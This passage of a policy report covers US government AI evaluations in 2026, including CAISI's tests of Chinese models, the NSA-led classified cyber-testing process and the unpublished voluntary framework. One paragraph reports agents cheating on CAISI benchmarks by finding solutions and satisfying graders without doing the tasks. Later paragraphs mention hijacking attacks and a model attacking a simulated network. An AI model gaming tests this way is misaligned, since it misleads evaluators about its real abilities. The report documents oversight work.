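The GLM-5.2 evaluation two months later shows why. CAISI found that model similar to GPT-5.2, which was about six months old, so China's measured lag was two months shorter than in the V4 Pro evaluation. The difference could be partly due to the change in tests, because CAISI had left out the abstract puzzles, where V4 Pro had some of its worst results.

Models can also get a good score without doing the work. NIST has published examples from CAISI's records in which AI agents cheated on its benchmarks. Some found the solution instead of working it out, and others satisfied the automatic grader without completing the task. CAISI searched its records with an AI tool, and its staff then checked the successful cases by hand.

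CAISI's findings could be biased, since Lutnick also told it to work for US dominance of AI standards. But it has published results that do not suit that aim. In 2025 it found that a US model cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but by May 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest US equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, and CAISI listed this among its main findings. In July it reported that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried had worked on GLM-5.2.

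Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, supported CAISI's evaluations in a letter released in June 2026, amid reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that its work on DeepSeek helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also asked the White House to let CAISI and the NSA work together.

### Who else took part

The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation is the only one of the five for which CAISI credited other US agencies. Those agencies helped build benchmarks, which is a smaller contribution than running the test or judging the results. NIST's announcement does not identify the agencies or the benchmarks they worked on.

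The later evaluations rely on CAISI's own tests and on public ones from universities, companies and other outside groups. CAISI built its hacking puzzles from a teaching platform at Arizona State University. It had also written private tests of whether models would answer dangerous questions about cyberattacks and biology. The biology test measures how readily and in how much detail a model answers, but not whether the answers are correct. Checking the answers would take the kind of specialist knowledge that the national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health were supposed to bring to TRAINS.

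The clearest case of joint testing was with a foreign government body, the UK AI Security Institute. It and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results a week after the model's release in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had the model attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best US models had done so in six or seven of ten. The two institutes cautioned that the network had no defenders and that setting off alarms carried no penalty.

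## Classified cyber testing led by the NSA, June to December 2026

In June 2026 President Trump put the NSA at the center of a new classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. CAISI, which had been running unclassified tests of the same ability, got no explicit role. The change followed Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in existing software, which attackers could use to break into sensitive systems. Anthropic and the administration at first tried to restrict access to Mythos. But *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that experts soon concluded that other companies, including some in China, had similar models or would before long.

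### Who builds the test and who decides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework through which companies could submit models. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

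The three agencies must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser and the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI. For the key determination about covered models, the NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials, but need not consult the Commerce Secretary. Commerce can therefore comment on the design of the process but has no assured say in that determination.

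The Treasury's role is less obvious, since it was not a founding member of the TRAINS Taskforce. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not directly oversee AI testing, but that Amazon had gone to him with concerns about Anthropic's safety. An unnamed source told Axios that critical infrastructure operators trusted him. Under the order, the Treasury leads a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

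Section 3 covers only cyber capabilities, not biological, chemical or nuclear risks. The Energy Department could take part only as one of the "other agencies, as appropriate".

### One model's path through the process

Suppose a company is finishing a model that can break into corporate networks without human help. It plans to give the model to a few banks and utilities on November 1, so that they can find the holes in their own systems before attackers do. Under the order, this is what would happen:

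1. The company asks the government whether the model is covered. It may skip this step, because the framework is voluntary.
2. Officials assess the model with the classified benchmark and compare the result with the threshold. They share the assessment with the company "as appropriate", so the company might learn little more than the verdict.
3. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to partners, in this case from October 2. The framework has to include protections against leaks, theft and misuse by insiders.
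4. The company and the government choose the "trusted partners" together.
5. The partners get the model on November 1. The company can release it to the public whenever it likes.

The 30 days end with the release to partners, which could come months or only a day before the public release. The order does not say what should happen if officials find a serious danger on the last day, and it does not require the company to fix anything.

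The order also says that nothing in section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 to block a release, but they keep any powers they have under other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Other developers may therefore think it unwise to refuse a voluntary review.

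The Congressional Research Service also saw weaknesses in a voluntary system. Major developers might stay out, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. If companies do take part, the government will hold sensitive details about their models that hackers would want to steal.

### The June 5 memorandum

Three days after the order, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It "rescinds and replaces" Biden's October 2024 memorandum and the guidance issued under it. CAISI therefore lost the presidential requirement that other agencies share their safety test results with it. It kept its agreements with developers and its 2025 tasks, but these do not bind the NSA or the Energy Department.

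Biden had addressed his memorandum to the Commerce Secretary, among others, but Trump left Commerce off his list of addressees. The table shows the tasks in Trump's memorandum most relevant to testing and security, with deadlines counted from June 5.

| Task | Agencies responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Plan secure computing facilities, including an AI test range for national security uses | The President's science adviser and budget director, with Defense, Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA | September 3 |
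| Form partnerships with AI companies to protect their technology, possibly including joint red-teaming | Defense, Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center | October 3 |
| Start exchanges through which agencies can share data and AI models | Defense, Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA | October 3 |
| Write a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with basic security practices | Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA, with Homeland Security, Energy and the Treasury | October 3 |
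| Submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security | Defense, through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence | October 3 |

Most of these tasks concern AI that the government uses. A standard method for testing a military system could also help CAISI, but the agencies must send their methods to the White House for review and publish them only "where appropriate". The partnerships are closest to CAISI's own work, since CAISI also has instructions to help developers protect their models. One threat the partnerships should address is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers.

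The memorandum's public text contains no substitute for Biden's instructions on testing commercial models for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers. The Energy Department may still do that work, and the memorandum's classified annex, due by September 3, may cover it. But no public presidential memorandum now specifies who should test a new commercial model for nuclear risks, or by when.

### A framework that only companies have seen

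On August 3 the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not disclose the contents. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The next day leading AI companies, including Meta and Nvidia, met officials at the White House and agreed to the arrangement.

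Outsiders know the framework's contents mainly from press reports and unnamed people. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies should reportedly submit models in nearly final form for review by officials from several agencies. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments that log access in detail, and the company's employees have limited use of them. The limit on employees would affect how companies use powerful models internally before anyone else has them, which the order does not mention.

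Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. If so, the process will not cover the Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most. CAISI can test those without anyone's permission and has done so repeatedly. The order does not have CAISI concentrate on open models while the NSA handles closed ones, though that division would make sense. Some developers of open models worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

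There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. Hacking tasks can reveal as much sensitive information as nuclear test questions, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on published tasks. Even a score can be sensitive. If a model can break into a common type of industrial controller, announcing this before the manufacturer has a fix would mostly help attackers.

This argument does not easily apply to the framework, which is not classified and which the government has already shown to several companies. The government could publish how long a review lasts, which agencies take part and how a company becomes a trusted partner without revealing any test questions. Americans for Responsible Innovation said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute criticized the process from the opposite side, calling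 it a "de facto licensing regime". That charge is hard to refute while the framework is unpublished, because outsiders cannot check how voluntary the process is.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported the suit on September 3. A week later, CBS News found that the White House had still not released the framework. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the National Cyber Director's office later wrote to the group declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

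Some members of Congress support the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would instead put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, said this oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress also look at funding and roles, because the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear who should do technical work such as developing the benchmark.

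### Does the NSA both set and apply the standard?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the order should not make the NSA director responsible for both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, because without an outside check, nobody with the right expertise could catch a mistake.

The order's wording supports only part of this. Section 3(a) requires the three agencies to develop the benchmark and "determine the threshold at which an AI model should be designated" as covered. The next sentence reads, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". The nearest thing "such a determination" could refer to is the choice of threshold. On that reading, the director sets the threshold, and the order does not name the official who decides whether a model meets it. Section 3(b) provides only that developers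 can ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies.

Most commentators instead read the sentence to mean that the director decides which models are covered. On that reading, the three agencies would set the threshold together and the director would apply it. The federation's objection holds only if the director has both powers, and the sentence gives the director only one of them.

The objection is stronger in practice than it is on the wording alone. The NSA helps to build the benchmark on either reading, and it has more hacking expertise than the Treasury or, probably, CISA. If the director sets the threshold, the NSA is also the obvious agency to judge individual models against it. The officials the director must consult all work for the executive branch, and the order provides no appeal for a company that disagrees. The order allows the agencies to share assessments with developers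 and researchers, who might notice errors, but the agencies choose when to share them.

The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centers have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would lengthen a review that now lasts at most 30 days, though the federation considers the delay manageable. It would protect the process more from company influence than from NSA influence, because the centers work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

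A second proposal would give NIST, CAISI's parent agency, a larger role. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This seems easier to adopt, since NIST could publish rules on which hospitals or power companies may use a model early without revealing how the NSA tests it.

### CAISI's leadership and its missing reports

CAISI had little stability while the NSA's process took shape. In April the administration picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run it and then reversed the decision. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the government hired and fired a director within days. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), which drew on unnamed sources and a Commerce official, leaves his departure less certain. A correction withdrew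 its earlier statement that Burns would leave CAISI, so he may have lost only the top job.

His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after roughly three months, as The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* reported. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head while keeping his NIST post. Commerce expected to name a permanent director soon, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*, but in November the Associated Press reported that there still was none. Raman's two jobs give CAISI one advantage, because the agencies that run the classified process must consult Commerce through NIST's director.

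In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the new order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized. The pause cannot have been complete, because CAISI published its evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. An exception for foreign models would fit the dates, but that is a guess. In August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still described publication as halted. Some technical work continued, including work on a chemistry benchmark from Scale AI in October.

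Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK's AI Security Institute and none by CAISI. CAISI may have found some and reported them privately. The UK institute also has more resources, with almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The Associated Press put the funding gap at about eight to one, with CAISI receiving $10 million a year. OpenAI and others asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

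The center's name changed to CAISSI in the autumn, matching Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", but the change did not settle who was in charge.

### Closer to the White House

On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. An unnamed Commerce official said that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce.

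The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former government officials, who also spoke anonymously, said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI. The accounts agree that control was moving toward the White House, but they do not establish whether the chain of command had formally changed.

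Such a change could help with CAISI's oldest problem, its lack of authority over other agencies, because a White House official can take a dispute to the President. The NSA director must also consult Kratsios and Cairncross, among others, about covered models. CAISI's experts could influence that decision by working for them, even though the order gives Commerce no part in it. Supporters told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump might also bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

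Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Staff might also exaggerate the faults of a company that is fighting with the administration, as Anthropic was over military uses of Claude. Publishing results would partly guard against this, because outsiders could compare CAISI's scores with their own. The reported pause removed that safeguard just as the White House took a closer interest in the center.

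A more secure CAISI has support among Trump's allies as well as his opponents. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, asks Congress to authorize the center, increase its funding, protect its mission from "political turnover" and give it "interagency levers". Such a law could give CAISI some of the influence for which it now depends on the White House.

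Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force in October. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it and that it has no statutory authority. It is meant in part to carry out a voluntary accord that AI companies signed with Trump in September. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up its own organization for safety and security standards. That organization could overlap with CAISI, which already helps industry develop voluntary standards.

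At its first official meeting, on October 15, the force adopted a charter and commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, will build a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). None of these tasks involves testing models, though CAISI and the NSA could use the incident reports to decide what to test for. The force has until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.
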